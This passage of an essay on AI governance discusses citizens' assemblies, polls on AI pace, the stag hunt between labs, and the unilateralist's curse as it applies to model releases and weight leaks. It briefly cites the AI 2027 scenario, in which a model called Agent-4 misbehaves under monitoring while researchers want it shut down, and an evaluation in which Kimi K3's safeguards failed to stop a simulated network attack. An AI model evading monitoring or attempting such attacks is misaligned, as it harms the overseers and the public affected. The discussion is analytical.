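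Eyal Benvenisti, a scholar of international law, proposes something between giving foreigners a vote and compensating them. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he argues that officials should hear the foreigners their decisions affect, take their interests into account and explain themselves. An American government that followed this advice would still make the final decision about a dangerous model, but it would have to listen to Indonesia first and explain its decision to the Indonesians.

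That would be much better than deciding over a private lunch. But a guardian's duty limits what someone may do with power they already have, and does not obviously give them more. Canada's duty to the farmers was a reason to clean up the smelter, but it would have been a very odd reason to expose them to a new danger that Canadian officials judged would benefit them on balance. The fiduciary argument therefore gives much stronger support to a government that restrains its AI companies than to one that lets them gamble.

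A government that makes AI choices for all of humanity is also like a guardian who favours one child. American officials owe their jobs to Americans, who may reasonably want to stay ahead of China and may accept risks for it that Indonesians would refuse. If a family guardian has such a conflict of loyalties, a court can appoint someone else.

The nearest equivalent for governments is the International Court of Justice, which can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its authority. Neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. If Indonesia believed they were risking its people's lives, it would usually need their consent to bring a case against them there.

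## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. A deliberative poll also starts with a random sample, but its members answer a survey before and after studying the question and never have to agree on anything. An election counts only the people a country allows to vote, but either of these methods could draw its members from any population, including everyone on earth. Most members would own no shares in an AI company and would not be running for office, so they would avoid the conflicts of interest that executives and presidents face.

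The public does not elect the participants in citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls. Before asking whether a few hundred strangers could have the right to decide for everyone else, we need to know how they are selected and what they do when they meet.

### From lottery to verdict

In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. It worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose director, James Fishkin, developed the method in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies.

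*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organizers found participants. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, from panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys. About a third were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of these and kept another 1,502 as a control group, who would answer the surveys without any discussion. Of those invited, 1,545 took part, fewer than one in ten of the adults interviewed.

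Volunteers never quite match the population, so pollsters weight their answers. If graduates make up 60% of participants but 40% of adults, each graduate's answer counts as two thirds and everyone else's as one and a half. YouGov repeated this kind of adjustment for age, sex and education until the sample matched the population on all three. In a citizens' assembly each member has one vote, so the organizers have to balance the membership beforehand. They typically write to thousands of random addresses, then hold a second lottery among the people who reply, with quotas for traits such as age, sex and region.

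Neither method corrects for traits that the organizers leave out. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while the Pew Research Center found that July that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots are evidently more likely to have tried one. Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative and report that users and non-users generally held similar views. But where they differed, non-users were usually more cautious, so the imbalance may have made the results somewhat more favorable to AI.

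The participants received background material, vetted by an advisory committee, that gave arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. They then met by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened when anyone was rude. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views, and at the end everyone answered the survey again.

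The control group shows how much of any change in opinion the discussion caused. If support for a proposal rose by 8 points among participants and by 3 in the control group, which had seen the same news that month, the discussion would account for about 5 points of the increase.

People might still change their minds for bad reasons, such as wanting to fit in, but *Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some reassurance. It found that groups tended to move toward positions that people had supported during the discussion, especially when speakers had justified them well. The novelty of an argument made no such difference. However, a good argument can persuade a group only if a participant makes it.

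A deliberative poll ends with the second survey. Members of a citizens' assembly usually meet over several weekends, draft recommendations and vote on them. They then give the results to whoever convened the assembly, who may have promised to follow them, promised only to consider them, or made no commitment.

### Five polls in one year

An ordinary poll is much cheaper. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national American polls from 2026. Across the five, 55% to 77% of respondents thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

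| Pollster and month | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% |
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
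| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down development | 55% |

Within about a week of each other, Quinnipiac and CBS both asked what AI companies should do. Thirty percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop, against 12% of CBS's. The margins of error, 3.5 and 2.5 points, are far too small to explain the gap. Quinnipiac's options for stopping and slowing both included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives a reason for restraint and suggests it would be temporary. CBS offered stopping, slowing, keeping the current pace or speeding up, without any such phrase. The samples also differed, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

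Other questions produced even higher figures. Austin reports that 86% of respondents in the same Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and that 63% in a Wall Street Journal poll favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. A campaigner for a pause could cite the 86%, while an executive who wanted to continue could cite the CBS finding that only 12% thought development should stop.

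But every pollster found a majority worried about the pace of AI development, and in three of the four polls that gave results by party, most Republicans were worried too. That is good evidence that the public does not accept AI companies going at full speed. It is much weaker evidence of what the public would choose instead, because respondents didn't have to say how long a pause should last or what to do if China carried on. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, Frazier (2026) says that polls give only "broad indicators" of how people may judge different proposals. A deliberative poll could ask people about the length of a pause, and about China, after they had spent a weekend on the subject.

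### What AI companies have asked the public

Several AI companies have tried public deliberation or something like it, and so have some governments and universities.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot to follow |
| Meta forum, October 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should treat users |
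| Meta forum, October 2024 | 887 people in five countries | How personal AI agents should be |
| National Deliberation on AI Policies, October 2025 | 202 people across the US and 52 from Colorado | Colorado's law on automated decisions |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | What AI agents should be allowed to do |

Meta's 2023 forum had a more visible effect on its participants' views than on the company. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, reports that views shifted by as much as 20.5% on some questions. The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and among Spanish participants it rose from 65.8% to 74.6%. After deliberating, most participants accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. Broxmeyer, who was Meta's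 governance director, wrote that the company's teams were reviewing the findings, which could "help plan for future work".

The 2024 forum extended the discussion to India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Afterwards Meta promised to publish more about how it was using the results, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, names no product or policy that the forum changed. It reports that participants liked AI agents that remember past conversations, then mentions "personal superintelligence on the horizon", a topic that was not among the forum's guiding questions.

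In 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy to give agents low-risk work but wary of giving them medical and financial tasks. They became more open to the riskier tasks if users had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* again lists participants' views but doesn't name anything Meta did in response. Elsewhere Meta explains that its forums often address long-term questions, so the answers may influence several decisions over time. That could be true, but such influence is almost impossible for an outsider to check.

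In 2023 Anthropic worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Anthropic removed duplicates, edited the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased than the standard one in some areas. She also points out that Anthropic went back to a small internal team, advised by outside experts and Claude itself, for the new constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026.

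OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore advised the programme and thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, which survey people around the world about AI. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, though only 28% thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities when it calculates a better outcome. Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used findings from the dialogues to question their assumptions and plan evaluations.

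Public bodies have chosen more political subjects. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, covered a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. California's government runs an online platform where residents deliberate about AI and work. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, Gardels presents the platform as a working example of mass deliberation assisted by AI.

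None of these exercises decided whether to pause or deploy a frontier system. No title in *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's list of its own projects, mentions such a question. The company forums started from the assumption that the product would exist. Participants could vote on whether a chatbot should be humanlike, but not on whether Meta should build a more powerful one.

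### Six levels of power

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) proposes a scale, based partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, for how much power an organization has handed to a democratic process. Applied to the release of a new AI model, the scale might look like this.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The executives |
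| 1 | Gives advice | The executives, after reading an assembly's report |
| 2 | Writes a decision that stands by default | The assembly, unless the company vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The assembly, when the company chooses to convene one |
| 4 | Starts automatically and binds | An assembly that meets whenever a model passes a set danger threshold |
| 5 | Controls its own rules as well | A system of public bodies that also sets the threshold |

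Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's exercise and Meta's forums at level 1. The Industry-Wide Forum and the Global Dialogues seem to belong there too, because the companies could do what they liked with the answers.

Meta has reached a higher level on a different subject, content moderation. Its Oversight Board regularly reviews decisions to remove or keep individual posts, and its rulings bind the company. Ovadya and colleagues grade this as level 4, though they add that Meta did not design the Board to represent the public. Still, if a company can commit to following a panel's rulings on posts, it could presumably find a way to make a similar commitment about dangerous models.

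Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision burdens outsiders who cannot easily avoid the effects, and those effects are large enough to justify consulting people. Their examples include the safety thresholds that a more capable model must meet before release. They also warn against moving up the levels too quickly, since a binding vote by an unrepresentative or badly informed group would commit everyone to a poor decision.

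### Abortion in Ireland, climate in France

Some governments have given assemblies much harder questions than any AI company has. A 1983 amendment to Ireland's constitution recognised the right to life of the unborn, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases, and for decades politicians were reluctant to reopen the subject. In 2016 the Irish parliament gave it to an assembly of 99 citizens chosen at random and chaired by a Supreme Court judge. They spent five weekends hearing from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision. In April 2017, 64% of those who voted recommended making abortion lawful for any reason, though most of them wanted a limit on how late in pregnancy it would be allowed.

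A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and the government called a referendum on removing the ban. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove it. One Project's *How to Make AI* credits Ireland's assemblies with breaking decades of deadlock on abortion and same-sex marriage. The assemblies did help, but the one on abortion had only level 1 power. Parliament could have shelved its report, and the right to change the constitution belonged to the voters.

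France's citizens' assembly on climate was more ambitious but achieved less. After the yellow-vest protests against a fuel tax, President Macron convened 150 citizens to propose ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. In June 2020 they submitted 149 proposals. Macron rejected three almost immediately, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and his government later weakened or dropped others. In February 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Macron also promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but it was never held because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

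The members had done their job, and *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* praises them for turning a distant emissions target into specific policies while arguing about who should bear the burden. Macron had promised something like level 2 or 3 but treated the proposals as level 1 when they became inconvenient. Anthropic treated its promise to pause its own development in much the same way. If an AI company agreed to obey an assembly, a court or regulator would need to enforce the agreement.

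The Irish assembly's recommendation, unlike 149 climate policies, could also be put to voters as a single question. Voters could likewise be asked, "Should companies stop training more powerful AI systems for two years?"

### Deferring to strangers

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks it would be wrong for an assembly to decide such a question by itself. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she argues that assemblies with binding power ask everyone else to defer blindly to a few people.

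Suppose 40% of the public favours pausing AI, and a random assembly of 100 people starts with the same split. After four weekends of evidence, 70 members favour a pause. The assembly no longer reflects public opinion, because the purpose of deliberating is to let members change their views. Because of discussions they took no part in, most of the public must now accept a pause they oppose. They cannot assume they would have changed their minds too. A member of the same age, sex and education may have very different values from theirs, and they cannot vote that member out.

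The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* uses a computer science term to describe such bodies as "lossy representations" of the public. Like compressed photographs, they lose detail, and what is lost may matter a great deal.

Lafont would keep assemblies and use them to criticize laws, draw attention to neglected problems and start public debates. On her view the 70 members should try to persuade the rest of the country, and the country should then decide.

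Landemore replies that every system of representation asks people to defer. Few citizens follow parliamentary debates, and members of parliament are on average richer and better connected than the people they represent, so voters are hardly better placed to know that a politician shares their outlook. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that a lottery, unlike an election, gives everyone an equal chance of holding power. Deference also need not be blind, since an assembly can broadcast its hearings, publish its reasons and take suggestions from outside, and the public can have the right to demand a referendum on the result.

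Landemore is right that Lafont's complaint applies to parliaments as well. But voters can dismiss members of a parliament at the next election, which they can't do to an assembly that has finished its work. An equal chance of being chosen is also a rather weak substitute for a vote. In a world assembly of 1,000 members, an adult's chance of being chosen would be about one in six million. Landemore's last safeguard, the referendum, answers Lafont best because it lets people outside the assembly reject its proposals. Ireland's voters had that power, so they did not have to trust the assembly's judgment.

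### Who writes the question

Choosing participants by fair lottery does not help much if the sponsor has already removed the important options. Meta chose the topic of its 2023 forum and the four participating countries, all of which have many Meta users. The Irish parliament also chose its assembly's topics, but Irish voters could vote its members out for choosing badly.

Cohen and Suzor warn that companies may, intentionally or not, keep contentious matters off the agenda and offer only the options that disturb their business least. They cite interviews with people who work on AI, which suggest that commercial labs mostly involve the public through quick consultations on narrow points, after someone else has defined the problem. They add that a process designed to reach consensus can hide that some people lost. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects that non-binding exercises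 run at a company's discretion leave out most of what democracy is for, which is to moderate struggles over power and resources.

If OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, had convened an assembly, it could have asked a perfectly random sample of humanity how closely to monitor Agent-4 while the company kept using it. The members might have given a thoughtful answer without learning that the safety researchers wanted to switch the system off.

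One remedy is to let another randomly chosen group set the agenda. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a standing council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot from former assembly members, has chosen the subjects for new assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament has to respond to the assemblies' recommendations and explain any that it rejects. A similar arrangement for AI would be uncomfortable for companies, but it would prevent them from choosing which subjects citizens consider.

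Assemblies should also be given questions they are able to answer. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that ordinary people are well placed to say how much risk a society should bear and for what purposes, and to judge afterwards whether officials acted properly. Working out why a model has started to misbehave requires specialists, who usually have to work quickly. Under this division of labour, diagnosing Agent-4 would have been left to specialists, but an assembly could have decided months earlier how much suspicion should be enough to shut a system down.

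### A witness for the slowdown

The most ambitious proposal would also use an assembly to help rivals trust one another. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) note that Altman and Musk took only hours to endorse Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that the race continues anyway because each company fears that the others will not slow down, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same about each other.

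They compare this to a stag hunt, a situation game theorists named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, but one who expects another to leave will go after the hare first.

Suppose a slowdown that every lab joins is worth 10 to each lab, slowing down while anyone else races is worth 0, and racing is worth 5 whatever the others do. A lab with one rival should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do so too. A lab with five rivals who decide independently must think each one is at least 87% likely to slow down, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. Six companies could therefore keep racing even if they all want a slowdown and think the others are fairly trustworthy.

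The hunters in a stag hunt will cooperate without coercion if they can see one another at their posts. Landemore and Tang therefore want verification and a witness whom every side believes. OpenAI has matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators in, which would help with verification. But the labs engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival lab would have reason to doubt the results, and a rival government would have even more. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly as the witness, one that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

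Whether this would work depends on the payoffs. If racing while everyone else slows down were worth 12 instead of 5, a lab would race even if it were certain that the others would slow down. In this prisoner's dilemma, a reliable witness would only assure a lab that wants to cheat that the others won't race. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown if the race might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump seems to see the payoffs differently. According to Hendrix, he told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins".

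The assembly would also have to be credible to people who might dislike its membership. If it matched the world's population, about 17 of every 100 members would be Chinese and four would be American. US officials might suspect that the Chinese members were under pressure at home, and secret ballots would only partly remove that suspicion. The members also couldn't inspect a data centre themselves, so they would have to rely on technical evaluators. They could, however, set the limits and choose the evaluators, both of which the labs do now.

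Lafont's objection is harder to answer here than in Ireland, because no institution can hold a referendum of the whole world. Landemore's plan, from August 2026, is meant to build authority in stages. AI models would first consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. Smaller numbers of people would then deliberate with one another online. National assemblies, and referendums where possible, would feed into a final global assembly, preferably convened by the United Nations. That assembly could approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

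For the first stage, Landemore would rely on the companies that already reach a billion people, so Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg would help run a consultation on how to limit their own power. She admits that the models might also distort the answers, since their values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries surveyed. She defends the plan by noting that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations kept the constitutions and corrected the exclusion.

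No court would enforce the finished document. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate every day but which has gained influence over the decades. She suggests that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of AI chips. That would put real pressure on Europe but very little on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

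## Lone actors and the unilateralist's curse

An AI company can release a model without waiting for a global assembly or anyone else to agree. If five companies can each build a dangerous model, the public will face the danger as soon as one of them releases it. That company's leaders may want what is best for everyone but overestimate how much good the model will do.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any one member of a group can act alone, well-meaning people act too often. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, or it might help someone build a terrible weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member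 disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

The scientist who talks may be as sensible as the others. Everyone's judgment is a little off, and the person who acts is the one who errs most in favour of acting. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a painting's worth wins it and probably pays too much.

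### The arithmetic

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so it would do more harm than good. Five people each estimate its value, and each will act if their estimate is above zero. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so nobody is biased. A person acts wrongly only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability p of about 16%.

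If only one person can act, the bad action happens 16% of the time. If any one of the five can act, the world avoids it only if all five judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.84⁵, or about 42%. The bad action therefore happens 58% of the time. In general, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that each person misjudges and N is the number of people who can act. With ten people, it is 83%. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, twenty countries are each able to cool the planet by themselves. With twenty actors, the probability is 97%.

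A majority vote among the five cuts the figure to about 3%, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake. The vote depends on the middle estimate, but when any member can act alone, the result depends on the highest one, which is more likely to be far too high in a larger group.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If the true value is +1 and any one of the five can veto the action, the most pessimistic person decides, and the group blocks a good action 58% of the time.

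| Rule for five people | Bad action (−1) goes ahead | Good action (+1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the veto with a Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. They also mention the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution, though some of those vetoes presumably reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes.

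Sincere errors alone would make a veto for each of eight billion people unworkable, even if nobody ever refused out of selfishness or spite.

*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies the reversal to censorship. A reviewer who can stop publication without the rest of the panel's agreement is acting alone, just like an author who publishes against everyone's advice. Davis suspects that people sometimes cite the curse to protect an interest group's power. The table gives some reason for this suspicion, since someone who cites only its first row can make any veto look prudent.

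### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people trying to serve the common good who could act, or block an action, on their own. Under this principle, they should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group no longer leans toward acting or blocking. They can do this by talking with each other, adjusting their own estimates, or following a group rule.

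Discussion is the best remedy when it is possible. If the five people shared their estimates and acted on the average, they would take the bad action only about 1% of the time. But they may not know who else is in their position, and they may still disagree after a long discussion. Sometimes they disagree about whether to share the information at all. A lab that discovered an easy way to make AI systems much more dangerous could not ask every rival for a second opinion without telling them what it had found.

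People who can't talk to each other can still allow for the curse, as experienced bidders do when they offer less than they think a painting is worth. Each person's decision to act matters only if nobody else would act, in which case the others have probably all judged the action to be bad. Each person should therefore require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much higher, assuming that the true values of possible actions also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four people only on an estimate above 1. With four people, the higher bar cuts the chance of taking an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but they also miss 6% of the actions worth +1.

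*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* finds that if everyone reasons this way and stays silent whatever they think, their silence reveals nothing about their opinions, so nobody has reason to distrust their own judgment. The solution is for people who favour acting to do so only some of the time. In the paper's example, 15 scientists are each right 75% of the time about whether a paper would be harmful. If they all followed their own impressions, at least one of them would publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. In the balanced strategy, each scientist who favours publishing does so with a probability of about 15%, and a harmful paper comes out 43% of the time. With a majority vote, it would come out 2% of the time.

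Under a group rule, people defer in what they do but not in what they believe, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". The rule might be to obey existing laws and customs, or to hold a vote and respect the result. People who cannot communicate could imagine how the vote would go and respect that result. American microbiologists made such a rule in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where participants agreed on safety guidelines.

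Obeying national law is not enough when the danger crosses borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse then applies among countries, because the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to permit it.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The figures for majority voting assume that people err independently. Five executives at one AI company have read the same test results and talked to the same colleagues, and they probably own the same shares. If one of them has overlooked a danger, the others may well have overlooked it too.

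| Correlation between errors | Bad action if any one of five can act | Bad action by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

When people's judgments are correlated, lone action is less dangerous, since five people who think alike give the group fewer separate chances to go wrong. Correlation also makes voting less useful, and at a correlation of 1, a vote among five people is no better than one person's judgment.

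Shared optimism is worse still. If all five overestimated the action's value by 1 on average, each would have a 50% chance of favouring it. If each could act alone, at least one would do so 97% of the time, and even a majority vote would approve the bad action half the time. In a comment under the post on censorship, Davis called this kind of bias a different and harder problem than the curse. A vote among the heads of AI companies, who have all bet their careers on AI going well, would have this problem, and so would the committee's vote in *AI 2027*.

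A committee that wants reliable votes therefore needs members who disagree for different reasons, and it should not press them to agree before they vote. One reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population where 90% of people take their opinion on a subject from the same guru. Following the guru would look like majority rule, but the 90% would amount to one opinion. Agreement is much better evidence when it comes from people who seldom agree.

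### A release, a leak and a resignation

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software, to a closed consortium. Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that a single company outside the consortium could release a comparable model and undermine the effort to fix the flaws first. On 30 April Willison (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be about as capable, and that it was already generally available. Schneier (2026) added that a smaller, cheaper model could match them with more help from its user. In June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic launched a public version of its model with unusually strict limits on its use.

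So the less cautious company determined whether the public got access to such a powerful model, as the curse predicts. OpenAI may still have been right to release GPT-5.5, which may have helped defenders more than attackers. OpenAI also had money at stake, unlike the selfless agents in the theoretical model of the curse.

Rivalry can produce the same result without any misjudgment. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) asks when a company should start a process in which AI designs ever better AI, and compares two companies facing this choice to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both neighbours like candles, and if the house is flammable, one neighbour's candles are enough to burn it down. Suppose candles are worth 1 to each neighbour, and each has an expected loss from fire of 1.5 if either lights them. Someone living there alone would not light any.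 But if you expect your neighbour to light candles, you lose 1.5 by sitting in the dark and only 0.5 by lighting your own. Both may therefore light candles even though both have estimated the risk perfectly.

Conitzer thinks people should be able to coordinate on the obvious alternative. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is less optimistic about a race that has already begun and in which the winner takes nearly everything. Each company would suffer the catastrophe no matter who caused it, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision about when to deploy. A company in such a race could follow all of Bostrom and colleagues' advice about its estimates and still deploy too early, so it would need a rule that also bound its rivals.

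The curse is worst when someone publishes a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, because one publisher is enough and the release can't be undone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best models with public weights trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking ability. A dozen companies may therefore soon have a dangerous ability that only two or three have today, and any of them could give it to everyone.

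In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. But in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot then published the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports.

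Experts disagree about whether such releases do more good than harm. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government to leave open models unrestricted. In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone weaponize a virus that would take years to defend against. If he is right, a vote among developers might one day stop a disastrous release. Without a vote, a single developer who disagreed with him could go ahead with the release, even if all the others agreed with him.

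The same arithmetic applies to employees. Suppose 200 people at a company can copy a model's weights, and each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly concluding that the weights should be public. The chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is 63%.

An insider who stops a project is vetoing it. If any one of five engineers could shut down a training run, they would stop 58% of the runs worth +1. The damage may be smaller than in the table, because rivals can continue similar projects, whereas nobody can reverse a leak. Insiders also have milder options. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote in a post that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Conitzer reports that the post went viral. Coxon gave other people a reason to reconsider and left the decision with them, which is closer to deliberation than to a veto.

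### Rabbits, rebels and Galileo

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually catch the mistakes of lone actors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it on for testing, because it must pass a long series of trials before it reaches patients. Most entrepreneurs are wrong about their ideas, yet a market economy does well by letting them try.

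Armstrong makes exceptions for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and disasters too rare for society to have prepared for. He named future AI as an example of all three. Rare disasters also leave little data, so people's estimates of them vary more and the curse gets stronger. If the standard deviation in the example were 2, at least one of the five people would take the bad action 84% of the time. Governments have begun to regulate AI since Armstrong wrote, but no AI model has to go through anything like the years of trials required for a new drug.

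*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a bolder objection, that people who defied everyone around them have done far more good than harm. Its examples include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles false; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It argues that the world already has plenty of pressure to conform, such as the fear of prison and the wish for promotion, and that a principle of conformity would add more.

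Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have improved history. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called such implications embarrassing. The 2016 version leaves Galileo out but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak.

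"The Unilateralist's Curse" replies that we may remember the triumphs of lone actors better than their failures, such as Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting, which started a plague. People may also once have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of boldness. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky, because centuries of inventions were in effect a single large bet on science that turned out well.

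Tubman, Galileo and Petrov are also poor counterexamples. The curse concerns people who all want the common good but disagree about how to achieve it, and the slaveholders who opposed Tubman did not share that goal. Galileo published an argument, which his readers could reject without risking their lives. Petrov held back, which may need less authority than going ahead. None of these cases resembles a company releasing a system that could kill everyone. History could not include a failed gamble of that kind, because no one would be left to record it.

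### The tallest person decides

Bostrom and colleagues mention a rule under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. In their model, this rule removes the curse, and the chance that one of five people takes the bad action falls from 58% to 16%, because only one person's judgment counts.

Being tall does not give a person the right to decide. If the tallest of five chief executives released a model that endangered Indonesians, telling them that choosing the decision-maker by height was statistically unbiased would not justify the release. A majority vote of the five would be more accurate, but it would give Indonesians no more say.

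Bostrom and colleagues recognise this difficulty. If two of the three people able to act are in favour but nearly all of the millions affected are against, they suggest that it might be morally better to count the millions' views. They also note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who decided against acquiring the ability. A company that refused to build a dangerous model because of the risk would lose its vote on whether to release one. They leave open who should vote, a question that statistics alone cannot settle. A bigger electorate might even be less accurate, since outsiders often lack relevant secret information.

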